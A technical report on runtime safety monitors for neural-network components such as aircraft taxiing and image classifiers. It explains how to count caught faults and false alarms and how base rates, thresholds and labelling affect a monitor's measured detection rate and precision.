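# Safety monitors for learned components: measuring interventions on real faults and false alarms

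## What a safety monitor does and how its decisions are counted

A safety monitor is a part of a machine that checks another part while the machine runs and intervenes when it classifies that part as unsafe. In this report, the monitored part is a learned component, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Examples include a neural network that estimates from camera images how far an aircraft has drifted from the centreline of a taxiway, and one that finds pedestrians in the video from a car. Aviation engineers usually call such a part a learning-enabled component.

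Engineers add monitors because nobody can yet show that a large network will behave acceptably on every input. But a monitor can miss a failure, or it can halt an aircraft or brake a car when nothing is wrong. Anyone testing a monitor has to count both kinds of mistake, in familiar conditions and in conditions missing from the training data.

### The monitor, the switch and the fallback

The usual arrangement, known as the Simplex architecture, has four parts. At every step the learned component produces an output, such as a steering command, and the monitor checks that output or the surrounding situation. A switch passes the command on unless the monitor raises an alarm, in which case it hands control to a fallback, a simpler behaviour that engineers can show to be safe in advance. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026)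 lists emergency braking, a safe hover and driving at restricted speed among the possible fallbacks. Simplex belongs to a wider family of designs called run-time assurance, for which ASTM, a standards body, has published a standard covering uncrewed aircraft.

A monitor can intervene without removing the learned component from control. A "shield", for example, only rejects or alters a single command. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a taxiing system for the aerospace company Collins that can slow the aircraft before resorting to a halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate.

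The same design works with a human in place of the learned component. In May 2016, a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, 2022). The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its automatic ground-collision system detected the coming impact, rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up when it was less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

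That system did not depend on how the pilot's mind worked, which is the main attraction of the design for neural networks. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a more complex main controller does not make it harder to prove that the monitor and fallback keep the machine safe, and that engineers need not repeat the proof when they change the controller. They add that a monitor should raise confidence in a controller that already deserves some, not substitute for that confidence.

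The argument holds only if the monitor and the fallback really are simpler to verify than the component, and Cofer names this as an open problem. A rule about altitude or speed is easy to write and check, but there is often no such rule for a network that reads images. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) notes that a condition on the values of individual neurons means almost nothing to a safety engineer, so many monitors for perception learn statistical patterns from the training data instead. These monitors have their own error rates, which engineers have to measure.

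Even with a perfect rule, it is difficult to time an intervention. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish the states that violate no safety limit from the smaller set of states from which the machine can still avoid violating one. A car heading toward a wall at 100 miles per hour from two feet away has not hit anything, but braking can't prevent a crash. The monitor therefore has to act on a prediction, before the violation. Some predictions will be wrong, and the machine will have stopped unnecessarily.

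### Why software tests do not rule out surprises

Aviation's demanding standard for ordinary software, DO-178C, requires developers to show that a program does what its requirements state and, as far as possible, nothing else. Developers write tests from the requirements, run them, and measure which parts of the code the tests executed. This measurement is called structural coverage. If every requirement has tests but some lines of code never ran, those lines may contain a function that no requirement calls for.

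This check is much less useful for a neural network. The code consists of a few loops that multiply and add, so almost any input runs all of it. The network's behaviour comes from its weights, the thousands or millions of numbers set by training. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found in *DeepXplore* that, for most of the networks they tried, one randomly chosen input reached 100% code coverage while activating fewer than 10% of the neurons.

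A stricter criterion, modified condition/decision coverage, requires tests to show that each condition in a branch can change the outcome by itself. *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (2017) describes two ways it fails. If the neurons use a smooth function such as the arctangent, the code has no branches and a single test satisfies the criterion. If the function branches, the number of combinations of branches grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and no test suite can cover them.

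The link from requirements to code is also lost in a neural network. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, explain that a reviewer can trace a line of ordinary source code to the requirement behind it, but cannot match particular weights to particular functions of the network. Developers can still test a network against its requirements, but they can infer little from a passed test about similar inputs. Pei and colleagues give the example of a driving network that correctly steered left on one road image but steered right into the guardrail on a slightly darker version of it.

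They proposed measuring how many neurons a set of tests activates and generating inputs that raise that number. The method found thousands of errors, but Zheng and colleagues report a view among specialists that accuracy, variety of inputs and neural coverage all give limited evidence about whether the complete system is safe.

### What a monitor can observe

Cofer sorts monitors by what they check. One kind checks the learned component's inputs and raises an alarm in regions where engineers know the component is weak or have no training data. Another checks the network's internal activations. In a simple version, engineers record the range of activations on training examples the network handled correctly, and the monitor rejects any new input whose activations fall outside that range. A third kind checks the outputs against fixed bounds or against each other. For example, a pedestrian who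 appears in one video frame and is gone in the next is probably a detector error. The last kind monitors the whole system instead of the network, using measurements such as an aircraft's position on the runway, speed or attitude.

These choices go with three ideas about what makes an input dangerous, and the literature often runs them together.

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions under which a component is designed to work. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's definition includes limits on environment, geography and time of day. Designers write the ODD down, so a monitor can often use simple rules and separate sensors to check whether the component is operating within it.

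An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is unlike the data on which the component was trained. Because training sets have gaps, an input can be OOD and still lie inside the operational design domain (ODD). The OOD category has no natural boundary. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened the small photographs of a standard image collection in steps and recorded how often a classifier named the object correctly. Accuracy was 94% on the originals and still 80% after the first step, then fell to 55% and 38%, but no step marks where the pictures left the distribution.

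An out-of-model-scope (OMS) input is one for which a particular model gives a wrong output. If *f*(*x*) is the model's output for input *x* and Ω(*x*) is the correct answer, the model's scope is the set of inputs for which *f*(*x*) = Ω(*x*), and all other inputs are OMS. A retrained model has a different scope. Even training inputs can be OMS, since *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) notes that the training set often contains examples that the finished classifier gets wrong. The term is not quite settled. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) applies it to inputs that fail to activate the internal features on which the network's answer normally depends.

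An OOD monitor that recognises unfamiliar inputs perfectly can therefore still reject unfamiliar inputs that the model handles well and accept familiar ones that the model gets wrong. Whether OOD detection is a sensible goal for a monitor is disputed.

### Real faults, false alarms and the eight-cell table

Evaluators need a written requirement for the learned component to count a monitor's mistakes. A real fault is a case in which the component breaks that requirement. A false alarm is an intervention while the component meets the requirement. A missed fault is a real fault on which the monitor does not intervene, or intervenes too late to help.

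The choice of requirement can change every figure that follows. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) describes a taxiing aircraft with two objectives. The functional objective is to keep the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline and its heading error within bounds, and the safety objective is to keep it from leaving the side of the runway. Suppose the permitted distance is two metres and the monitor stops an aircraft that is three metres off the centreline, on a runway wide enough to make that harmless. The stop counts as a caught fault if the requirement is the two-metre bound, but as a false alarm if only runway departures count as faults.

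A monitor's rates also depend on the unit of counting. A case may be one image, one run or one flight, and rates for different units are not comparable. A false-alarm rate of 5% per run may be tolerable, but at 5% per image, a monitor checking ten camera images a second would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average.

Each case has three yes-or-no properties: whether the conditions resembled the training data, whether the component met its requirement, and whether the monitor intervened. This gives eight possible combinations.

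| Conditions | Learned component | Monitor intervened | Monitor did not intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training data | Within requirements | False alarm in familiar conditions | Correct non-intervention in familiar conditions |
| Like the training data | Outside requirements | Fault caught in familiar conditions | Missed fault in familiar conditions |
| Unlike the training data | Within requirements | False alarm in unfamiliar conditions | Correct non-intervention in unfamiliar conditions |
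| Unlike the training data | Outside requirements | Fault caught in unfamiliar conditions | Missed fault in unfamiliar conditions |

Test campaigns often record few or no cases in which conditions are unfamiliar but the component still works. Sometimes the test design makes such cases impossible. For example, a classifier whose only labels are "cat" and "dog" cannot classify a frog correctly. In other campaigns, testers want to demonstrate a failure, so they choose fog or glare severe enough to break the component. In some, testers never check whether the component worked. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) describes a common scheme in which testers label each image as altered or normal and score the monitor on those labels, without checking the network's answer. The survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) likewise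 groups unsafe, anomalous and out-of-distribution (OOD) executions in the class that a robot's failure monitor should detect.

A very crude monitor can look perfect if the test includes no difficult conditions in which the component still works. Suppose the component works in all of 500 runs in clear weather and fails in all of 500 runs in fog. A fog detector that uses no information about the component will catch every fault without a false alarm. If the fog is lighter and the component works in 400 of the 500 foggy runs, the detector still raises an alarm in all 500. Its false-alarm rate is then 400 out of the 900 runs in which the component works, or 44%, and only one in five of its alarms is for a real fault.

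Some engineers would object to calling a stop in unfamiliar fog a false alarm, even if the component would have coped, because stopping there is prudent. The objection has some merit, since there is little reason to trust a component in fog if it has no training data for it. But the stop disrupts operation equally whatever it is called, and a designer who accepts such stops should know how much disruption they cause. Recording them under "unfamiliar conditions" keeps track of that disruption without deciding whether they are false alarms.

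### Rates, and how the share of faults changes them

Most calculations need only four totals: faults caught (true positives, TP), faults missed (false negatives, FN), false alarms (false positives, FP) and correct non-interventions (true negatives, TN). The total number of cases is *n*. The detection rate is the share of real faults that the monitor caught. The false-alarm rate is the share of fault-free cases in which it intervened. Alarm precision is the share of interventions that responded to a real fault.

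Guerin and colleagues introduced three further measures that divide by the total number of cases, *n*. In their general form, Safety Gain is how much the monitor improves expected safety, Residual Hazard is the danger that remains despite it, and Availability Cost is how much it reduces the system's ability to do its job. Dario and colleagues use the simplest form, in which each case counts as one and the measures become TP/*n*, FN/*n* and FP/*n*. Safety Gain and Residual Hazard then add up to the share of cases with a real fault. The simple form treats all faults as equally bad, even though a car that reads a stop sign as a 30 limit may kill someone, while one that reads a 30 limit as 20 is a nuisance.

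For example, a monitor with a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5% might check 10,000 runs in each of two campaigns. The component fails in 1,000 runs of the first campaign and 100 of the second.

| Measure | Formula | 1,000 faulty runs | 100 faulty runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | TP/(TP + FN) | 900/1,000 = 90% | 90/100 = 90% |
| False-alarm rate | FP/(FP + TN) | 450/9,000 = 5% | 495/9,900 = 5% |
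| Alarm precision | TP/(TP + FP) | 900/1,350 = 67% | 90/585 = 15% |
| Safety Gain | TP/*n* | 0.090 | 0.009 |
| Residual Hazard | FN/*n* | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| Availability Cost | FP/*n* | 0.045 | 0.0495 |

The monitor is the same in both columns, but two out of three alarms are real in the first campaign and fewer than one in six in the second. Alarm precision, the share of alarms that are real, equals *pd*/(*pd* + (1 − *p*)*r*), where *p* is the share of faulty runs, *d* is the detection rate and *r* is the false-alarm rate. As faults become rarer, false alarms from the many good runs come to outnumber the real alarms. For half of all alarms to be real when 1% of runs are faulty, the false-alarm rate must fall from 5% to about 0.9%.

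Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false-alarm rate, not the ability to detect attacks, limits what an intrusion detector can achieve. The same problem appears in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), a study of failure detectors for AI agents built on language models. In its test set, 144 of 165 runs had failed, and precision was between 0.97 and 0.99. The paper calculates that one of its detectors, with a detection rate of 63% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, would have a precision of 0.25 if 5% of runs failed and 0.06 if 1% did.

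A test campaign with a higher share of faults than occurs in service therefore overstates a monitor's precision. Testers have good reason to run such campaigns, since waiting for rare failures is slow and expensive, but they should recompute the precision for the share of faults they expect in service.

Detection and false-alarm rates do not depend on the share of runs with faults, so they are better figures to carry from one case to another. They can still change with the mix of operating conditions. Suppose a monitor raises false alarms in 2% of fault-free runs under familiar conditions and in 40% under unfamiliar ones. If half the fault-free runs in a test campaign are under unfamiliar conditions, the overall false-alarm rate is 21%. If the share in service is one in twenty, the rate would be about 4%. The two conditions therefore need separate counts, and an overall rate means little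 unless the testers also state the mix.

Both rates also depend on the score threshold at which the monitor raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more faults but also stops more good runs. Many papers report the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for all thresholds. It measures how well the score separates faulty from fault-free cases, but it does not show how many false alarms operators will see at the single threshold used in service.

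### Labelling runs that the monitor stopped

All these counts assume that the tester knows, for each alarm, whether the component had really failed. This is easy to check on a fixed set of labelled images, because the correct answers are recorded whatever the monitor does, but often impossible on a moving machine. For example, if the monitor predicts that an aircraft is about to exceed its permitted distance from the centreline and stops it, the tester cannot see whether the network would have corrected itself a second later.

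Counting every stop as a caught fault hides false alarms and inflates the detection rate. In the campaign with 1,000 faulty runs, the log would hold 1,350 stops and 100 faults that the monitor missed. A tester who assumed every stop was justified would report a detection rate of 93% and no false alarms, even though the monitor had stopped 450 good runs.

Testers can recover the missing outcome in three ways. In shadow running, the monitor records its alarms but cannot intervene, so the component carries on and testers see what real faults lead to. In replay without the monitor, testers run the same scenario again in a simulator with the monitor switched off, as Guerin and colleagues did with a simulated car. Testers can also save the complete state of a simulation at intervals and restart it from there with and without an intervention, as *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues,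 2026) does for robot arms.

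## Aircraft taxiing: a network trained at one time of day and tested at another

In 2020, Collins Aerospace published a demonstration of safety monitors on a neural network that steers an aircraft along a runway. Boeing supplied the taxiing system, and Collins worked on the monitors with Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, funded the work through its Assured Autonomy programme.

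The network takes images from a camera on the wing and estimates the cross-track error, the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline. It also estimates the heading error, the angle between the aircraft's nose and the centreline. A conventional controller turns the two estimates into steering commands.

Cofer gives two requirements for the complete system. It must keep the aircraft on the runway or taxiway, and it should minimise unnecessary stopping. Without the second requirement, a monitor that immediately stopped every aircraft would pass. The second requirement sets no numerical limit, so testers can use it to compare two monitors but not to fail one.

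### Three position estimates and a check on the images

Three of the monitors estimate the cross-track error without using the network's output. The system prefers the GPS monitor, which performs best and tracks the aircraft's position by adding up velocity readings from a satellite receiver. The computer-vision monitor finds the painted centreline with conventional edge and pattern detection. The system uses it when GPS is unavailable or has the larger error, and to reset the GPS position. The inertial monitor adds up acceleration measurements, starting from the best estimate from GPS or vision. The system uses it only when both of the others are unavailable.

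The resets are important because an estimate that adds up measurements gets worse with time. A constant error of 0.05 metres per second in sideways velocity makes the position wrong by 3 metres after a minute. The inertial monitor adds up its readings twice, so a constant error of 0.01 metres per second squared makes its position wrong by 18 metres in the same time.

A selector continually picks the monitor with the highest confidence and passes its estimate to a contingency manager, which decides whether to intervene. Collins generated both programs from formal specifications and proved that they follow them. The proof does not cover the accuracy of the estimates, so if the selected monitor reports high confidence in a wrong position, the selector will pass that position on and still meet its specification.

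The fourth monitor checks whether the camera image resembles the training data. Byun and Rayadurgam (2020), in *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance*, describe a check of this kind from the University of Minnesota. It uses a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks in which one compresses an image into a short list of numbers and the other rebuilds the image from that list. Training pushes the lists for ordinary images towards a bell-shaped distribution around zero. If an image compresses to the numbers *z*₁ to *z*ₖ, its confidence score is

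exp(−(*z*₁² + … + *z*ₖ²)/2*k*).

An image at the centre scores 1. The score is 0.61 if every number lies one standard deviation from zero, and 0.14 if every number lies two standard deviations from zero.

Byun and Rayadurgam ran the check in real time on a prototype taxiing system. They compared a normal view with views of the end of the runway, skid marks and the runway's edge. The scores roughly followed how common each view was in the training data. The score therefore measures familiarity rather than accuracy, and they note that its performance still needs evaluation.

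Collins used the similarity check only to help the system recover from a temporary intervention, so its mistakes have different effects from a position monitor's. If the score is too low, the aircraft waits longer than it needs to. If the score is too high, a faulty network regains control, but the position monitors are still running and can intervene again.

### Slowing down before stopping

The contingency manager issues one of three commands: NORMAL, SLOW or HALT. It issues NORMAL when the estimated position is near the centreline, and the network then steers at full speed. It issues SLOW when the estimated position is further out, and HALT when it is further still. The manager also predicts where the aircraft would stop if it braked now, and can order SLOW or HALT based on that prediction even if the current position is still acceptable.

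SLOW exists because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. Suppose an aircraft brakes at 1 metre per second squared while pointing 5 degrees away from the centreline. It needs 50 metres to stop from 10 metres per second and drifts 4.4 metres sideways, compared with 12.5 metres and 1.1 metres from 5 metres per second. At the higher speed, the monitor has to trigger a halt 3.3 metres further from the runway's edge, so it will stop more aircraft that would have corrected themselves.

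The extra time at low speed helps the monitor as well as the network, because the monitor's own uncertainty can shrink in that time, for example when the vision monitor resets a drifting GPS position. A short disturbance may then pass without a halt.

A table that records only whether the monitor intervened does not distinguish between graded commands, such as slowing and halting. Suppose a monitor slows 12 out of 100 good runs and halts 2 others. Its false-alarm rate is 14% if slowing counts as an intervention and 2% if only halts count. The 2% rate applies to the requirement about unnecessary stopping, but an operator who cares about delays needs both rates.

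If the network makes an error but recovers after the aircraft slows, testers need to replay the run without the monitor before they can classify it.

### Networks trained badly on purpose

To test the monitors, Collins created faults by training networks on too narrow a set of images. It trained one network only on morning images and had it steer the aircraft at 16:00, and trained another only on afternoon images and had it steer at 12:00. The project's page on the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal calls this a "simulated defect".

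Cofer presents the 16:00 case twice, first without the monitors and then with them, and reports that the monitor intervened to maintain safety. The 12:00 case appears only with the monitors, which issued SLOW and HALT commands based on the predicted cross-track error.

Cofer's presentation does not give the number of runs, interventions or false alarms, and neither do the abstracts of the two conference papers on the demonstration, *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing* (2020) and *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2020). According to the second abstract, the architecture can maintain safety when the network has defects. This claim covers caught faults but not how often the monitors would stop an aircraft whose network was working.

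In the eight-cell table, the 16:00 case is a fault caught in unfamiliar conditions. There is no published count for any cell, so nobody can calculate a detection rate, a false-alarm rate or an alarm precision from these accounts.

The tests on a real aircraft have the same gap. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes Boeing's trials with Collins, the University of California, Berkeley, and SGT, in a simulator and on a small test aircraft. When noise or an obstruction spoiled the camera feed, the safety method stopped the aircraft until it could resume. DARPA does not say whether the network would have steered badly on the spoiled images. If it would have steered adequately on some of them, those stops were false alarms.

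### Searching a simulator for failures

Testers can also search for conditions in which a network fails without changing its training. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) describes such a search on Boeing's system, which the paper calls TaxiNet. Boeing gave the Berkeley researchers the network without telling them which images it had been trained on, so they did not know which conditions the training had missed. They later learned the training settings, trained their own copy and repeated the experiments. The published figures come from the repeated experiments.

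Their toolkit, VerifAI, chose the aircraft's starting position and heading, the time of day, the type of cloud and the amount of rain. A flight simulator then ran TaxiNet for 30 seconds under those conditions. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Since many runs began up to 8 metres away, the researchers gave the aircraft 10 seconds to get within that limit, after which it had to stay there.

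VerifAI also scores how close each run came to breaking the requirement. If an aircraft must stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline throughout, the score is 1.5 minus its largest distance from the centreline in metres, so a run that strays 4 metres scores −2.5. A search algorithm can use these scores to move towards conditions where the system does worse.

Failures were so common that random sampling was enough to find them. TaxiNet met the requirement in only 55.2% of over 4,000 runs, and the aircraft left the runway in 9.1%. When the researchers replaced the network's estimates with the true position in the failed cases, the controller met the requirement every time, so the network's errors caused all of these failures.

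Some causes were easy to see. TaxiNet did badly in the dim early morning, and it veered off the runway where a crossing runway hid the markings. Its poor performance from 2 to 3 p.m. under clear skies was more puzzling, because the images were bright and it did very well at noon. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's own shadow entered the picture shortly after noon. When they reran the afternoon with shadows switched off in the simulator, the fluctuations disappeared.

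They then retrained the network on images from a wider range of conditions. The last column of the table below is a calculation for the hypothetical monitor from the previous section, which has a 90% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate. Only runway departures count as real faults in this calculation.

| Training images | Met the centreline requirement | Left the runway | Alarm precision of the hypothetical monitor |
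|---|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55.2% | 9.1% | 64% |
| Random sample of conditions | 82% | 3.9% | 42% |
| Evenly spread sample of conditions | 83% | 0.6% | 10% |
| Extra images from the crossing and the runway's start | 86% | 0.5% | 8% |

With the original network, nearly two in three alarms would be real, while with the best network about one in twelve would be. Precision measured on a poor network therefore does not apply to the improved one that an airline might use. If every breach of the centreline requirement counted as a fault, precision for the original network would be 94%.

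Retraining with the extra images from the crossing improved performance there but made it worse along the rest of the runway. In a separate experiment, adding images of the crossing to an existing training set lowered the share of successful runs from 82% to 73%.

VerifAI can also concentrate its samples on failures. After about 1,200 runs of one such search, it drew about 79% of its starting positions from the 200 metres around the crossing. This is an efficient way to collect faults for testing a monitor, but the sample can't be used to estimate how common faults are in service.

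The 2020 campaign had no monitor, but its method can supply the data to build one. *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* (Torfah, Junges and colleagues, 2021) cuts simulated runs into short segments and labels each one by whether the aircraft breaks a requirement within a set number of steps afterwards, which depends on how long the fallback needs. A monitor then learns to predict the label from signals that are reliable during operation, such as the weather and the time of day. The paper advises against using the camera images, because they may be misleading the network.

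Segments also help the monitor ignore brief disturbances. In an example from Torfah and colleagues, the aircraft recovers after a small patch of skid marks, but a long stretch could take it off the runway. A monitor that reacted to every patch would raise many false alarms.

### NASA's map of safe conditions

In *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (2022), NASA researchers He, Schumann and Yu mapped the conditions in which the same kind of taxiing system works or fails, and used the map to set a monitor's rules. They fitted a statistical model to simulated runs and used it to choose which conditions to simulate next, favouring those near the boundary between success and failure. This saves a lot of time, since one run down the whole runway takes about three minutes.

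Their results depended heavily on the permitted cross-track error. With varied starting positions and headings at 9 a.m. in clear weather, the same network succeeded in almost no runs at a limit of 30 feet (9 metres), about half at 40 feet, and all at 50 feet. A 30-foot limit would therefore leave almost no good runs on which to measure false alarms, and a 50-foot limit would leave no faults.

At the 40-foot limit, the success rate was satisfactory only between about 9 a.m. and 1 p.m. He and Schumann, in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (2024), explain that the network had learned only from images taken at 9 a.m. It did better around noon than at 9 a.m., then got worse after 2 p.m., when the aircraft's shadow fell on the runway. One rule in their monitor therefore allows the system to operate only between 9 a.m. and 2:30 p.m.

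Such a rule is easy to verify, but it stops every run outside the window, including those that would have succeeded. If half the runs at 8 a.m. would succeed, the rule produces one false alarm for every fault it prevents at that hour. It can also miss faults, because performance has already begun to drop by the last half hour of the window.

The map allowed a more selective rule for dirt on the camera lens. He and colleagues placed a simulated black square at different points in the image and found that it did no harm at many of them. The risk was high near the horizon and in an area close to the front wheel. Their monitor compares the position of the dirt with this map, because shutting the network down for any spot of a certain size would cause "numerous false alarms". He and Schumann add a milder intervention than stopping. When a spot covers one of the first network's weak areas, the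 monitor switches to a second network that performed worse overall but was less sensitive to dirt.

The monitor also tolerates short violations of its rules, again to avoid false alarms. One example rule raises an alarm only if a heading error above 10 degrees lasts more than 10 seconds. An aircraft that started on the centreline and held a 10-degree error at 5 metres per second, the speed limit in another rule, would drift 8.7 metres sideways in that time. It would still be within the 40-foot limit but far outside Boeing's 1.5-metre limit, so how long a violation the monitor can safely tolerate depends on the requirement it protects.

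Switching between networks needs a delay as well, or the system could alternate rapidly between them. In the 2023 conference version of the paper, He and Schumann give a rule that switches to a second network only if the image has been fuzzy for 10 seconds and that network has not been active for the past 20 seconds. The NASA papers explain how these rules should reduce false alarms, but they do not count alarms with and without the rules.

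### Are badly trained networks a fair test?

There is a good case for Collins's method because the errors come from a real network reacting to real differences in light, and testers can reproduce them whenever they like. The mechanism is also realistic, since NASA received its network as a finished prototype and it failed in the afternoon because its training data lacked afternoon images. For a monitor that measures position by GPS, the cause of an error hardly matters, because a drift of five metres is equally dangerous whether it comes from a shadow or a software bug.

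The speed and size of the drift still matter, because a badly trained network may make large errors that are easy to catch. A good network that lets the aircraft drift slowly towards the limit would be a harder test.

The method is also a weak test of whether the monitors fail at the same time as the network. At 16:00 in clear weather the painted centreline is still visible, so the vision monitor can use it. Where two runways cross, the markings disappear, and neither the network nor the vision monitor can see them. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* lists obscured markings among the possible causes of a runway departure. To test the value of having several different monitors, engineers need faults such as missing markings, preferably with GPS unavailable too.

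This test is particularly easy for the similarity check, because every image in the run comes from a time of day the network wasn't trained on, and a clock could flag them just as well. Fremont and colleagues also found failures at favourable times and places, for example when the aircraft started at an extreme angle. The test includes no such cases, so it cannot show whether the check misses faults under familiar lighting.

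A network does not always fail at an hour missing from its training. NASA's network did better around noon than at 9 a.m., the only hour it had learned from. A similarity check might well have rejected those noon images, and each rejection would have been a false alarm. So although the network in Collins's 12:00 case had learned only from afternoon images, we can't tell whether the halt was necessary without a run in which the monitors were off.

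A wrong estimate does not always make the aircraft fail, either. He and Schumann found that both of their networks misjudged the position in certain areas, but the aircraft still taxied satisfactorily with each network because the controller compensated. *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (2023) notes that most methods for detecting anomalous inputs work at the component level. If the requirement is to stay on the runway, testers have to label whole runs rather than individual estimates.

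The most basic limitation is that the engineers know what the training data lacks, because they removed the afternoon images themselves. Cofer's later talk, *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns*, addresses unexpected outputs from inputs that training did not cover. Testing with a planned gap can show that the monitors respond to one such failure, but it gives no estimate of how many others exist or how often they would occur.

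Collins's method could still produce useful rates if testers ran both a well-trained and a badly trained network at every hour of the day, with and without the monitors. At NASA's three minutes per run, 100 runs of each combination in each of 12 daylight hours would take 240 hours, or ten days, on one simulator. The results would fill most of the cells that the published accounts leave empty.

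## Image classifiers: unfamiliar inputs compared with actual errors

The published taxiing demonstrations leave most of the eight-cell table empty. Tests of image classifiers, which assign one of a fixed set of labels to a picture, can fill much more of it, because testers have the correct labels for thousands of pictures. In these tests, a real fault is a wrong label, and an intervention discards the classifier's label.

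Many researchers score a monitor on whether it rejects out-of-distribution (OOD) pictures. Guérin and colleagues argue that they should instead score it on whether it rejects out-of-model-scope (OMS) pictures, the ones that the network gets wrong. The monitor is often the same in both cases. Engineers fit it to the training data and set it to reject whatever looks too different. An OOD score doesn't depend on the network's answers, so a monitor can score perfectly even if the network gets half of the familiar pictures wrong.

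### Correct answers rejected and wrong answers accepted

The two scores differ when the network classifies an unfamiliar picture correctly, so rejecting it is a false alarm, or misclassifies a familiar one, so accepting it is a missed fault. The brightness example from Guérin and colleagues gives an idea of how often each happens. It used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. The network's accuracy fell from 0.937 on the original pictures to 0.804, 0.552 and 0.379 at the three levels of brightness.

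Suppose a monitor recognises brightened pictures perfectly and checks 10,000 originals and 10,000 brightened copies. The table shows its results when scored on the network's errors.

| Brightness | Faults caught | Faults missed | False alarms | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Alarm precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First level | 1,960 | 630 | 8,040 | 76% | 46% | 20% |
| Second level | 4,480 | 630 | 5,520 | 88% | 37% | 45% |
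| Third level | 6,210 | 630 | 3,790 | 91% | 29% | 62% |

This monitor detects OOD inputs perfectly in every row, but at the first level four out of five of its alarms are false. The 630 missed faults are original pictures that the network gets wrong, so detecting brightness better would not catch them. The detection rate, false-alarm rate and alarm precision all improve down the table only because the network gets worse while the monitor's behaviour stays the same.

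One way to keep the OOD concept is to define a set of pictures as out of distribution when the network's accuracy on it falls below a chosen limit. Guérin and colleagues accept that this definition is unambiguous. However, it applies only to sets of pictures, so a monitor that must accept or reject each picture as it arrives can't use it, though it could help an operator notice that performance has declined over the past hour.

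### Three kinds of shift

Researchers build their unfamiliar test pictures in three main ways.

- **Novelty**, or semantic shift, means that the picture shows something outside the network's list of labels. The frog shown to a cat-and-dog classifier is an example.
- **Covariate shift** changes how a picture looks but leaves its correct label the same. Rain, blur, sensor noise and changes in brightness are examples.
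- **An adversarial attack** is a deliberate change, usually too small for a person to notice, that someone makes to cause a confident wrong answer.

The borders between types of unfamiliar input are not always clear. Guérin and colleagues ask whether a photograph of a dog is still a dog once heavy brightening has removed most of the detail. Dario and colleagues use "semantic shift" more broadly, to include unusual features of known objects and unusual interactions between them. A network may well recognise a known object with an odd feature, so an error is certain only for entirely new classes.

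A classifier is bound to be wrong about a picture of a class it was not trained on, such as a butterfly shown to a CIFAR-10 classifier, but it may be right about a corrupted picture of a known class. False alarms in unfamiliar conditions can therefore appear in tests with covariate shift, such as corrupted pictures, but not in tests with new classes. The operator usually cannot tell from an alarm which kind of shift caused it. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that standard detectors typically fail to distinguish corrupted pictures of known classes from pictures of unseen classes.

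### Perfect OOD detectors on 27 datasets

Guérin and colleagues tested how well a picture's familiarity indicates whether a classifier will label it correctly. They paired each of three standard image collections, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), with nine unfamiliar sets, three for each kind of shift. The novel pictures came from collections with different classes. For covariate shift they brightened, blurred or pixelated the test pictures, and they made the adversarial pictures with three published attack methods. This gave 27 datasets, and testing each with two network designs, ResNet and DenseNet, gave 54 scenarios.

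The evaluation began with a hypothetical monitor that rejects every unfamiliar picture and no others. The tester already has labels showing which pictures are unfamiliar, and can work out the monitor's decisions from them without building it.

On the novelty datasets, the flawless OOD detector's alarm precision on actual errors was necessarily 1. Its median detection rate was below 0.93, so in most of these scenarios it missed more than 7% of the network's errors. Detection rates were even lower for covariate shift and adversarial attacks, and precision fell well below 1 because the networks classified a large share of the altered images correctly.

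The 0.93 figure depends heavily on the proportion of novel pictures in the test. If a network gets 6.3% of familiar pictures wrong, as in the brightness example, and half of all pictures are novel, a perfect OOD detector catches 94% of the errors. If only one picture in twenty is novel, it catches 46%, because most errors are then on familiar pictures. Novel objects are presumably much rarer in service than in these test sets, so the experiment probably understates the problem.

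The researchers then compared six real monitors. Two use the network's internal features, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. The Mahalanobis monitor measures how far a picture's features lie from the average for each class, and Outside-the-Box rejects features outside the ranges it recorded in training. The other four use the scores the network gives each label. One takes the highest probability, another combines all the scores into an "energy", and the last two repeat these calculations after ReAct, which clips unusually large features.

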